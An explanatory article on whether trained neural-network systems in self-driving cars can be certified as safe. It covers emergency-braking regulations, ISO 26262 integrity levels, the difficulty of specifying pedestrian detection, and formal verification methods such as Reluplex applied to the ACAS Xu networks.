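# Can Trained AI Systems Be Certified as Safe? The Case of Self-Driving Cars

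## What does it mean to certify a machine, and what changes when it is trained?

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent body, that a product or process meets stated requirements. It began with machines that people designed part by part and later extended to software that people wrote line by line. Self-driving cars rely instead on learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Authorities have nonetheless begun to approve these cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Five years earlier, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers on the problem and concluded that no certification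 method for machine-learning software yet existed.

Automatic emergency braking, now standard on almost all new cars in the United States, illustrates the difference. A car with this feature brakes by itself when a crash is close and the driver has not reacted. An engineer can write a short rule in code for when to brake. The car also has to detect what is in its way, and it usually detects pedestrians with a neural network that engineers have trained on pictures of them.

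### The rule and the network

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers automatic emergency braking. It defines the time to collision as the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, and it requires the system to demand braking of at least 5 metres per second squared when a collision is imminent. An engineer might turn this into a rule: when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, brake at 5 m/s². (The 1.2 is an invented figure.)

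An inspector can check that rule with a pencil. At a speed of v metres per second, braking begins 1.2v metres from a stationary car. Stopping takes v²/10 metres. The car therefore stops in time at any speed up to 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, and above that it hits the obstacle at √(v² − 12v). The regulation's 2020 text sets a highest permitted impact speed for each approach speed, so the inspector can put the two side by side, here for an unladen passenger car on a dry road:

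| Approach speed (km/h) | Impact speed under the rule (km/h) | Highest permitted (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 9 | 15 |
| 50 | 18 | 25 |
| 55 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 32 | 35 |

The rule passes if the brakes act instantly, but real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, and a careful inspector would include that delay in the calculation. A delay of 0.2 seconds lowers the highest safe speed from 43 to 36 km/h, so the rule now fails, because the regulation requires the car to avoid any contact at 40 km/h. The engineer fixes this by changing 1.2 seconds to 1.4 in the rule, and everyone involved can predict what the change will do.

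The network, by contrast, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. The first layer takes in pixel values from the camera, and the last might output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the picture is to contain a pedestrian. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless.

Training changes the weights a little at a time. Suppose the network gives 0.30 for a picture that a person has labelled "pedestrian", so the right answer is 1. The training software measures the error, for instance as the square of the gap between the two numbers, which is 0.49. For every weight, it then works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. If raising one weight by 0.01 would move the answer to 0.307 and the error to 0.480, the software raises that weight. In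 symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η sets the size of the step. The software then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures. After very many steps, the network gives high numbers for pictures with pedestrians and low numbers for the rest, including, if training has gone well, pictures that were not in the training set.

An inspector can open the finished file and read every weight in it, such as 0.0132 or −0.4071, though there may be many millions of them. No line in the file corresponds to a rule about legs or pushchairs. If the network misses a woman behind an umbrella, the developer can't fix it by changing a single number from 1.2 to 1.4. The developer collects pictures of people with umbrellas and trains the network again. This changes a great many weights at once, so the developer must then test whether the network still finds the people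 it found before.

Tambon and colleagues describe the shift from programmed to trained software as a move from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules that determined a system's behaviour, whereas training derives the rules from data. The specification, which used to cover only the code, must therefore also cover the data and the learning process.

### Checking against the document, and checking against the street

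Engineers check a system through verification and validation. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what is needed in the conditions where people will use it. The hand calculation above was verification, so it did not establish whether 5 m/s² is the right number for a real street.

A car could meet the pedestrian pass marks in the 2020 text of UN Regulation 152 and still do little for most of the people at risk, because those marks were set for bright conditions, with at least 2,000 lux of ambient light. In the United States, 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The UN text states that type approval cannot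 cover all traffic conditions, and it prohibits the braking system from switching itself off or drastically changing its strategy outside the tested ones.

For the pedestrian network, the problem arises earlier, at verification. The specification amounts to "find the pedestrians", but nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the labelled pictures serve as the definition. A developer can count how many pedestrians the network finds in pictures held back from training. This is useful evidence, but it only measures how well the network agrees with the labels in a sample of pictures.

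### Standards, regulations and certificates

In most engineering, a standard is a document that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes and companies choose to follow. ISO 26262, for example, covers faults in car electronics. American law confusingly also uses "standard" for binding rules. A regulation has the force of law. A certificate is a statement that one product or process met the requirements of a particular version of a particular document. The first two digits of an approval number under UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking, identify the version by its series of amendments. A later series tightened the pedestrian test, with a phase-in from May 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), so two cars with valid approvals can have passed different tests.

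Binding rules often incorporate voluntary standards. NHTSA's braking rule, for example, takes its specifications for test dummies and target vehicles largely from ISO standards. The rule also describes what an earlier voluntary commitment achieved. In 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the American light-vehicle market promised to fit low-speed emergency braking to nearly all new models by September 2022. About 90 percent of the light vehicles that they and others built that year had it. But the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h, faster than the promise covered, and NHTSA concluded that only regulation would ensure a minimum level of performance in every car.

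### Type approval and self-certification

Before selling a car in Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval, which is an authority's permission covering every vehicle built to an assessed design. Under UN Regulation 152, the manufacturer applies with a description of the vehicle type and documents on the basic design of the braking system. It also gives a technical service a representative vehicle to test. If the vehicle passes, the authority grants approval, and each car of that type carries a mark with a circled "E" and the number of the approving country. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval without repeating the assessment.

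The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply and may then sell them. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) states that the agency issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles. The agency's reasons for this arrangement are lower cost and a faster route to market. Since 1968, NHTSA has run its own compliance tests on vehicles that manufacturers have already declared compliant. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in the American standards govern this testing by the agency, and that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run them on it. By a strict definition, self-certification is hardly certification, since no third party makes a finding before sale.

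So the same car can face quite different tests in Europe and America. Under the UN text of 2020, an unladen car that approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h may hit it at 35 km/h and still pass. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the American braking standard, FMVSS 127, as requiring the car to avoid contact altogether at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The standard also requires the car to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. It makes automatic emergency braking compulsory, whereas the UN regulation applies only to cars that have it and leaves each country to decide whether to require it.

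Manufacturers have until September 2029 to meet the stricter rule, and on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed giving most of them until September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In 2024 the agency had called the rule's performance levels practicable because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the target in tests. Regulators can misjudge what the technology will do even for one manoeuvre on a test track.

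The split between the two legal systems also explains why two sets of global rules were produced in 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation serves countries with type approval, which recognise one another's approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The template becomes law in a country only when that country writes it into its own rules. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving.

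An inspector who watches a car stop in front of a dummy doesn't need to know whether a trained network or handwritten code detected the dummy. In that sense, track tests of braking can already certify learned behaviour. They work because the behaviour is narrow enough to specify in a table of speeds.

### Who is driving, and where

Driving as a whole does not fit in such a table, and how much has to be certified depends on how much of the driving the machine takes over. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. Emergency braking is level 0. A level 1 feature either keeps the car in its lane or controls its distance from the car in front, and a level 2 feature does both at once. All of these are driver assistance, and in its chart of the levels SAE (2021) tells the human "you are driving" whenever such a feature is on, even with feet off the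 pedals. From level 3 upwards, the human is not driving while the feature is on, even in the driver's seat. A level 3 feature may still ask the human to take over. A level 4 feature will not, and the chart's example is a local driverless taxi. A level 5 feature can do the same everywhere and in all conditions.

The levels describe who has which role, not how well anyone performs it. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. The levels apply to features rather than to whole cars, so one car may have a level 2 feature for the motorway and a level 4 feature for the car park.

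For certification, the important distinction is between supervised assistance and driverless operation. If an assistance system misses a pedestrian, the human driver is supposed to see them. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the entire driving task. At level 4 it has no human driver supervising it, so if the pedestrian network misses someone, the car does too.

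No ADS on the road is meant to work everywhere, so each has an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams as one example and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as another. The ODD makes it possible to state a finding of safety, because "safe" becomes "safe on these streets, below this speed, when it is not snowing". An inspector can read the written ODD. But the trained network has its own domain, which depends on what its training pictures contained, and nobody wrote that domain down, so the inspector cannot tell from the ODD where the two differ.

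### Modules and end-to-end systems

In the braking example, the network and the rule work in sequence in the same car. The network reports a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, and the rule divides 14 by the closing speed. Engineers can build a whole driving system this way, with separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path, and steer and brake. Some modules are code and some are learned. Learned modules can also handle tasks beyond perception. Tambon and colleagues mention one that learns to merge between lanes from feedback on the results of its own actions.

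A modular design lets an inspector check individual parts for the cause of a failure. After a crash, the log may show that the detector reported nothing, or that it reported the pedestrian in time but the planner selected a bad action. A developer can also test each part alone and put hand-coded limits on a learned part.

An end-to-end system is one learned model that performs the whole driving task, taking in camera images and other sensor data and producing a path or a steering and braking command. The number 14 may not appear anywhere in between, nor may any time to collision, and the braking rule from the start of this section is no longer written out, because the model's learned weights determine braking along with everything else. To partly address this, some developers train the model to list detected objects as an extra output, or let a conventional program veto its commands. But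 the extra output only accompanies the decision, and the model may have braked, or failed to brake, on some other basis.

### What the finding would have to be

Whether anyone can certify such a system depends on what "certified" has to mean. It may mean that someone has proved how the system behaves. The pencil calculation was a small proof of this kind. It showed that if the brakes work and the distance is correct, the rule stops the car short of a stationary obstacle at every speed up to a limit. But the proof assumes that the distance is correct. When the network fails to report the pedestrian, the car never applies the rule, so the proof, though still valid, doesn't show that the car will stop.

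A weaker claim is that the remaining risk, including the risk from misses, is below some bound. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles, sets such a bound. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This claim is about how often things go wrong, so it allows individual failures, and supporting it takes a great deal of evidence.

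The authority may instead examine the developer. It audits the developer's processes for finding and controlling risk (the safety management system) and reviews the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its use. The European Commission says it supplements performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation because automated driving is complex. An audit can establish whether and how thoroughly the company looked for cases where its network misses pedestrians, and what it did about them. But even a conscientious company can put a car on the road that misses more pedestrians than a human driver would.

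The global rules of 2026 combine the last two meanings. According to Inside Global Tech's description of the drafts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a claim about risk, and must do so through a safety management system and a safety case that an authority or assessor reviews. The rules call for claims, arguments and evidence, not a mathematical proof.

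## What do car safety standards assume about software?

Long before authorities wrote rules for automated driving, carmakers could use the voluntary standard ISO 26262 to argue that their software was safe. ISO first published the standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers functional safety, which means protection from the harm that malfunctioning electronics can cause. It sets out how carefully engineers must work, and most of its detailed instructions on software only make sense if a person wrote the software.

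### From a hazard to an integrity level

The work begins before any software exists, when engineers describe the system and look for ways its failure could hurt someone. NHTSA (2018) published a full example for lane centring, a feature that steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. Analysts at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center listed 24 functions of a generic system and combined each with seven guidewords, such as "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For example, one function calculates the steering force needed to bring the car back to its path. Combining it with "incorrect direction" gives a malfunction in which the car steers out of its lane. The analysts identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard, and reduced these to five hazards for the whole vehicle.

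The analysts then rated each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm.

One of the five hazards is that the system steers too little and the car drifts off the road. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the driver, who should be supervising, has stopped paying attention. The car hits a rigid object beside the road, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than 10 percent of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. The driver is unlikely to react in time, so controllability is C3.

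A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. For classes from 1 upwards, the table amounts to adding the three numbers:

| Sum of S, E and C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) |

The drifting car scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. If an attentive driver could easily correct the drift (C1), the sum would be 8, which is ASIL B. NHTSA's analysts rated this hazard B for systems that keep the driver engaged and D for systems that don't. They rated all five hazards D at automation level 3 and above. They found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability in a car that nobody is driving, so they assumed the worst controllability class for levels 4 and 5.

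The ASIL determines how rigorous the development of lane centring must be, but its calculation doesn't include how often the feature will fail. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level, without anyone having to measure an error rate. For a trained network, developers can easily measure an error rate on a set of pictures, but it is much less clear what rigorous development would consist of.

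### From a safety goal to code

Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Here the goal is to prevent steering so weak that the car leaves its lane. Engineers break the goals down into requirements for functions, then for the technical system, and then for hardware and software. The lane-centring study derived 47 functional safety requirements from its analyses.

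Software engineers then design an architecture, divide it into units and write the code for each unit. They test in the opposite order, starting with single units, then units in combination, and finally the complete software against its safety requirements. Engineers draw this sequence as a V, with specification and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. The documents from every stage go into the safety case. If the work has been done properly, an assessor can trace a piece of code through them to the hazard it guards against.

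ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers the software stages. Much of it consists of tables of methods with a grade for each ASIL. Style guides, for example, are "recommended" at ASIL A and "highly recommended" from B to D. A company may replace a listed method if it explains why the substitute meets the same requirement. This gives neural network developers some freedom if a substitute exists.

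### What the checks would mean for a network

Part 6 calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to the software unit that fulfils it. For the emergency-braking rule in the previous section, an engineer can point to the line that compares the time to collision with 1.4 seconds. But an engineer can trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" only to the network as a whole, which has labelled pictures in place of a detailed specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, object that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the examples in it and a specification covers every possible input. They also suspect that nobody could write the missing specification, since people seem to recognise pedestrians partly from examples and not only by rules.

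Part 6 also lists walk-throughs and inspections, in which colleagues check the design and code for mistakes. A colleague reading the braking rule might notice that it divides by the closing speed and ask what happens when that speed is zero. Nobody can review a network weight of 0.0132 like this. Losing this check matters because, as Salay and Czarnecki observe, everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. A reviewer who could follow the network's logic would recognise bad logic even without a specification. Reviewers can still read the labelling instructions and the training code, but these only show how the network was made.

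Coding rules are meant to prevent common programming mistakes. Part 6 gives the example of MISRA C, a set of rules for the programming language C. Typical rules limit complexity, forbid recursion or ban using one variable name for two things. The program that multiplies a network's inputs by its weights can comply with all these rules even if the weights are random numbers.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that have occurred at least once. For the braking rule, tests at 1.0 and 2.0 seconds cover both branches. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the rule is "brake when the time to collision is below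 1.4 seconds and the driver is not already braking harder", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Code that no test has reached suggests that either a test is missing or the program contains something that isn't in the requirements.

A typical network uses every layer to process a single picture, so one test can run practically every line of the program and bring statement coverage close to 100 percent. Researchers have proposed alternatives, such as counting how many of the network's units become active for at least one test picture. But no requirement specifies what any particular unit is for, so the result is hard to interpret even when the tests have activated every unit.

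Even ordinary testing is hard to apply to trained networks. In conventional software, programmers can fix every error on the inputs they have tested, so under Part 6 each failed test is serious and calls for investigation. A trained network normally gets some of its test pictures wrong, and its developers release it knowing this.

### How many of the methods survive

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the 2011 edition of Part 6. They sorted the 34 that concerned individual software units by whether a developer could apply them to a machine-learning component directly, after adaptation or not at all. About 40 percent of the 34 did not apply at all. The directly usable ones were mostly black-box techniques, which involve only inputs and outputs. Fault injection also carried over, since a tester can cut connections in a network or change weights at random and observe the effect. Most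 of the highly recommended techniques that carried over did so at the lower ASILs, so the standard fits machine learning least well at the highest-risk levels.

The follow-up study counted 83 methods and examined why they drop out. Salay and Czarnecki gave each method a weight R of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score is ΣCR/ΣR, where C is 1 for a usable method and 0 otherwise, averaged over the four ASILs. They calculated it for two kinds of handicapped component:

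| Component | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand its logic | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but people cannot understand its logic | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network has both limitations. The study gives no score for that combination, but the score cannot be higher than that in either row, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These figures are rough, since they rest on two researchers' judgement and treat methods of the same grade as equally valuable. They also predate the second edition, but its table of coding topics keeps all eight old entries, one of them slightly reworded, and adds one on concurrency.

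Both studies recommend adapting the standard. In the 2017 paper, the researchers proposed that it define required techniques by their purpose. For instance, it could require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer instead of banning repeated variable names. They would still require a complete specification, but only where one is possible. They also advised against encouraging end-to-end systems, which have no stable parts to assess because retraining on a slightly different data set can rearrange any internal structure they have.

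The 2018 report adds a step before development starts. Engineers must program any safety requirement they can fully specify, and may train a network only for the others. They would program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", using suitable sensors, and train a network to "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". The network's developer would then specify what they can, such as that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall, and separately specify what the data must cover. This approach is sensible for a modular car but gives little help with an end-to-end system, which the report leaves out of its scope.

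*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) is harsher, concluding that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs", or deep neural networks. It reports on six workshops with industry partners in Sweden, from a project whose members included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The participants could not say how much test coverage of a network would be sufficient, or whether the standard should treat a network as a single software unit. In an accompanying survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 29 said their organisations considered machine-learning features particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared.

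The survey dates from 2017 and used a convenience sample, and none of its respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The conclusion also draws on the Waterloo group's earlier analysis, so it is not entirely independent support. The main disagreement is over the remedy. Borg and colleagues called for new standards rather than patches to ISO 26262.

### A miss without a malfunction

Even if the software methods were adapted perfectly, a second gap would remain. Part 6 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO states that it does not address "the nominal performance" of the electronics. Suppose every component works as built: the camera is clean, the processor multiplies correctly and the memory holds exactly the weights that training produced. The network could still give a woman behind an umbrella a score of 0.2, and the car wouldn't brake.

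The standard might still cover this case if defects in a training set count as faults, as Salay and colleagues propose. They argue that the resulting failure, a wrong output for some input, is the same kind that ordinary software produces. This works well if, say, someone labelled hundreds of pedestrians as lamp posts, but less well if all the labels were right and the woman looked unlike anyone in the training pictures.

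Whether her case counts as a malfunction then depends on how the developer wrote the requirement. If the requirement is to detect all pedestrians, every network is faulty from the start. If it is to detect 99 percent of the pedestrians in the test set (an invented figure), the network can miss her and still meet the requirement.

The workshop participants also raised the possibility of treating misclassifications like hardware failures. Electronic parts fail at random, so the standard accepts a low failure rate and sets target values for it. But random faults affect individual cars, while all cars that carry the same network will make the same mistake when they receive the same picture. ISO has since addressed hazards that arise without a malfunction in a separate standard, ISO 21448.

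### What the standard still covers

The gaps concern the trained component, but most of a self-driving car is not trained, and ISO 26262 applies to those parts much as it does to a conventional car. Detecting a pedestrian is useless if the brake controller loses power. The lane-centring study identified 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults across the control module, sensors, steering, brakes and displays, including neighbouring systems that a driverless car would also need. The standard also helps protect the network itself from memory errors, which can alter its weights. Part 6 recommends error-correcting codes at every ASIL, and these protect weights just as they protect other data.

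The standard also allows engineers to lower the requirements on the network itself. In ASIL decomposition, they split a safety requirement between redundant channels, each of which can meet it alone. If the channels are sufficiently independent, one or both may have a lower level than the original. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM (ordinary quality management). The last option suits a network. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal in which the complex driving function needs only QM, while a much simpler "safety cage" meets the higher level and can trigger an emergency stop.

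Salay and Czarnecki give an example of how this might work for pedestrians. A programmed detector runs alongside the trained pedestrian detector and reports any object in the car's path, without identifying it. The car must not hit anything that this second detector reports, so the woman behind the umbrella is safe even if the network misses her. Engineers can specify the second detector fully and develop it to a high ASIL by the usual methods.

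But a channel this crude sometimes stops the car for the wrong reason, and the workshop participants pointed out that needless emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions. It also cannot predict that a person on the kerb is about to step out. If a decision depends on knowing what an object is, the simple channel needs some of the same perception that made the network necessary. An end-to-end system has no internal division along which to split a requirement, so decomposing one requires adding a separate channel from outside.

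Independence is also hard to show. Two networks may both miss the woman because neither training set contained enough umbrellas. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate trained branch for each type of sensor, so that perception continues if the camera or the laser scanner fails. The paper presents a concept, reports no test results, and leaves verifying independence to future work. The branches also feed into one shared representation, where an error could affect everything after it.

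### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and lists it as due for revision. In January 2024, the testing company UL Solutions expected a third edition in 2027 (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). Slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), narrowed this to the last quarter of 2027. The expected date has since slipped to the second quarter of 2028, with a second draft due at the end of 2026, according to a timetable in *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) from the training firm Omnex.

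The new edition is supposed to deal with machine learning directly. UL Solutions expected it to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex on software configuration, and the Chinese version of the company's announcement also lists guidance on handling training data. The Waterloo researchers wanted this kind of adaptation. ISO has also produced a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which is closer to what the Swedish group called for.

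## Can a trained network be specified and verified?

A new edition of the standard may describe how to verify a trained network, but developers can only verify a network against a specification. The specification for the pedestrian detector still amounts to "find the pedestrians", and somebody has to turn that into requirements an engineer can check.

### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

Suppose an engineer tries to define a pedestrian with a rule about pixels. A region of the picture counts as a pedestrian if it is taller than it is wide, with a skin-coloured patch near the top and two darker strips below. The rule misses a man in a balaclava, a woman in a long coat and a child bending down for a ball, and it accepts a mannequin in a shop window. The engineer can add a clause about coats, but nobody has a definition of a coat in pixels either.

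Adding more clauses will not fix this, because pixels record light, not whether something is a pedestrian. A woman produces dark pixels at dusk and bright ones at noon. If she takes a step to the left, almost every pixel value in that part of the picture changes. But a life-size photograph of her on the side of a bus can produce nearly the same pixels as she does, and if the pixels are identical, no rule based on pixels can tell the two apart.

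Listing every possible picture with its right answer, instead of writing a rule, is impractical because there are too many pictures. A colour picture of only 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 19,500 digits.

### The training set as a partial specification

A labelled training set is a tiny part of such a list. It specifies the answer, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, only for the pictures x₁ to xₙ. Many different networks fit the same training set but disagree on other pictures, and the random weights at the start of training partly determine which network the developer gets.

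A random sample can miss rare cases. If one pedestrian in a million (an invented figure) carries a ladder that hides their head, a random sample of a million pedestrians has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. Developers can stage or simulate rare scenes, but only the ones they have thought of.

The data used to specify a network may also come from the wrong place. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest for programs that prove statements about networks. One of its test cases is a set of networks that recognise German traffic signs. The largest network was right on 96 percent of German test pictures, 88 percent of Belgian ones and 82 percent of Chinese ones, although the researchers had removed from the Belgian and Chinese sets every type of sign that the German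 set lacked. The German pictures had not fully specified what the same types of sign look like in other countries.

The labels can also contain mistakes. Suppose the people who label the pictures tend to overlook pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. Training then teaches the network to overlook them too. If the same people labelled the test pictures, the test will count the network's misses as correct and a better network's detections of the hidden pedestrians as false alarms.

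Training also picks up any pattern that helps to predict the labels, whether or not it holds outside the data. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training pictures are on pavements and crossings, the network may give a low score to a person standing on a motorway. Test pictures from the same streets contain the same pattern, so testing on them won't reveal the problem.

An end-to-end system has an even looser specification. Developers often train it to imitate recordings of human drivers, so the "right answer" at each moment is whatever the driver did. But drivers speed and follow too closely. Even when they drive well, the recording shows only one of several acceptable actions and doesn't mark which other actions would have been dangerous.

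### Traffic law as a specification

Traffic law already describes how to drive, but only parts of it are precise enough to serve as a specification. A speed limit is precise, but California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility and traffic. British law judges careless driving against a "competent and careful" driver, and the global rules of 2026 apply that standard to self-driving vehicles.

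Legislators use words like "reasonable" because they can't list every situation in advance, and they leave courts to decide individual cases afterwards. An engineer has to turn "reasonable" into numbers before the car is on the road. Precise rules can also conflict with good driving. A driver may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van, and a self-driving car that never crosses one will block the street.

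### What a proof has to show

Engineers can still write specifications for some networks, and for some aspects of others. They can then attempt formal verification, which means proving a statement about every input in a set instead of testing a sample. Usually, they try to prove that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y. For example, X might be all situations in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y might be all outputs except "no danger".

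Much of this work concerns networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Consider a toy network that helps to keep a car in its lane. The input x is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output is how strongly the car should steer back. There are two hidden units:

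h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), f(x) = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that the output must not exceed 1.5 for any x from −1 to 1. An engineer can't test all of the infinitely many values in that range, but can calculate bounds that hold for every one of them. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2.

This calculation, known as interval bound propagation, is correct, but its bound of 2 is too loose to prove the specification, which sets a limit of 1.5. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x. The output could reach 2 only if both equalled 1, which would require the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time.

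Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and the output is x. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and the output is −x. In both cases the output is at most 1, so the specification holds.

### Why exact checking is hard

Verification programs split cases in the same way. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which standard algorithms handle easily. Once the program has fixed the state of every ReLU, it can settle that case quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which for 300 ReLUs is a 91-digit number.

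A shortcut that works on every network is unlikely to exist. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause with inputs a, b and c:

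y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For "not C", the network first calculates 1 − C. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was efficient on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle efficiently. It would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists doubt can be solved efficiently.

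This applies to the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. To avoid splitting units into separate cases for as long as possible, the Reluplex program starts with trial values for all the units, lets some temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units tightened the bounds enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

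### The aircraft networks

Reluplex was tried on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, less than 3 megabytes in total, to reproduce the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

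Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on, in just under eight hours total. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

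In a third result, the property the researchers had specified turned out to be too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant, but this behaviour was acceptable. A proof therefore depends on someone having specified the right property. The US Federal Aviation Administration lists this as a separate requirement, "intent", in its proposed Overarching Properties for airborne software, which Tambon and colleagues describe. Intent requires the defined behaviour to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.

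In 2017 Reluplex timed out on two of the ten properties, though for one of them it timed out on only 4 of the 45 networks. At the 2026 competition, three programs each settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so a further argument is needed to show that aircraft following the advice avoid each other.

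### Checking every input

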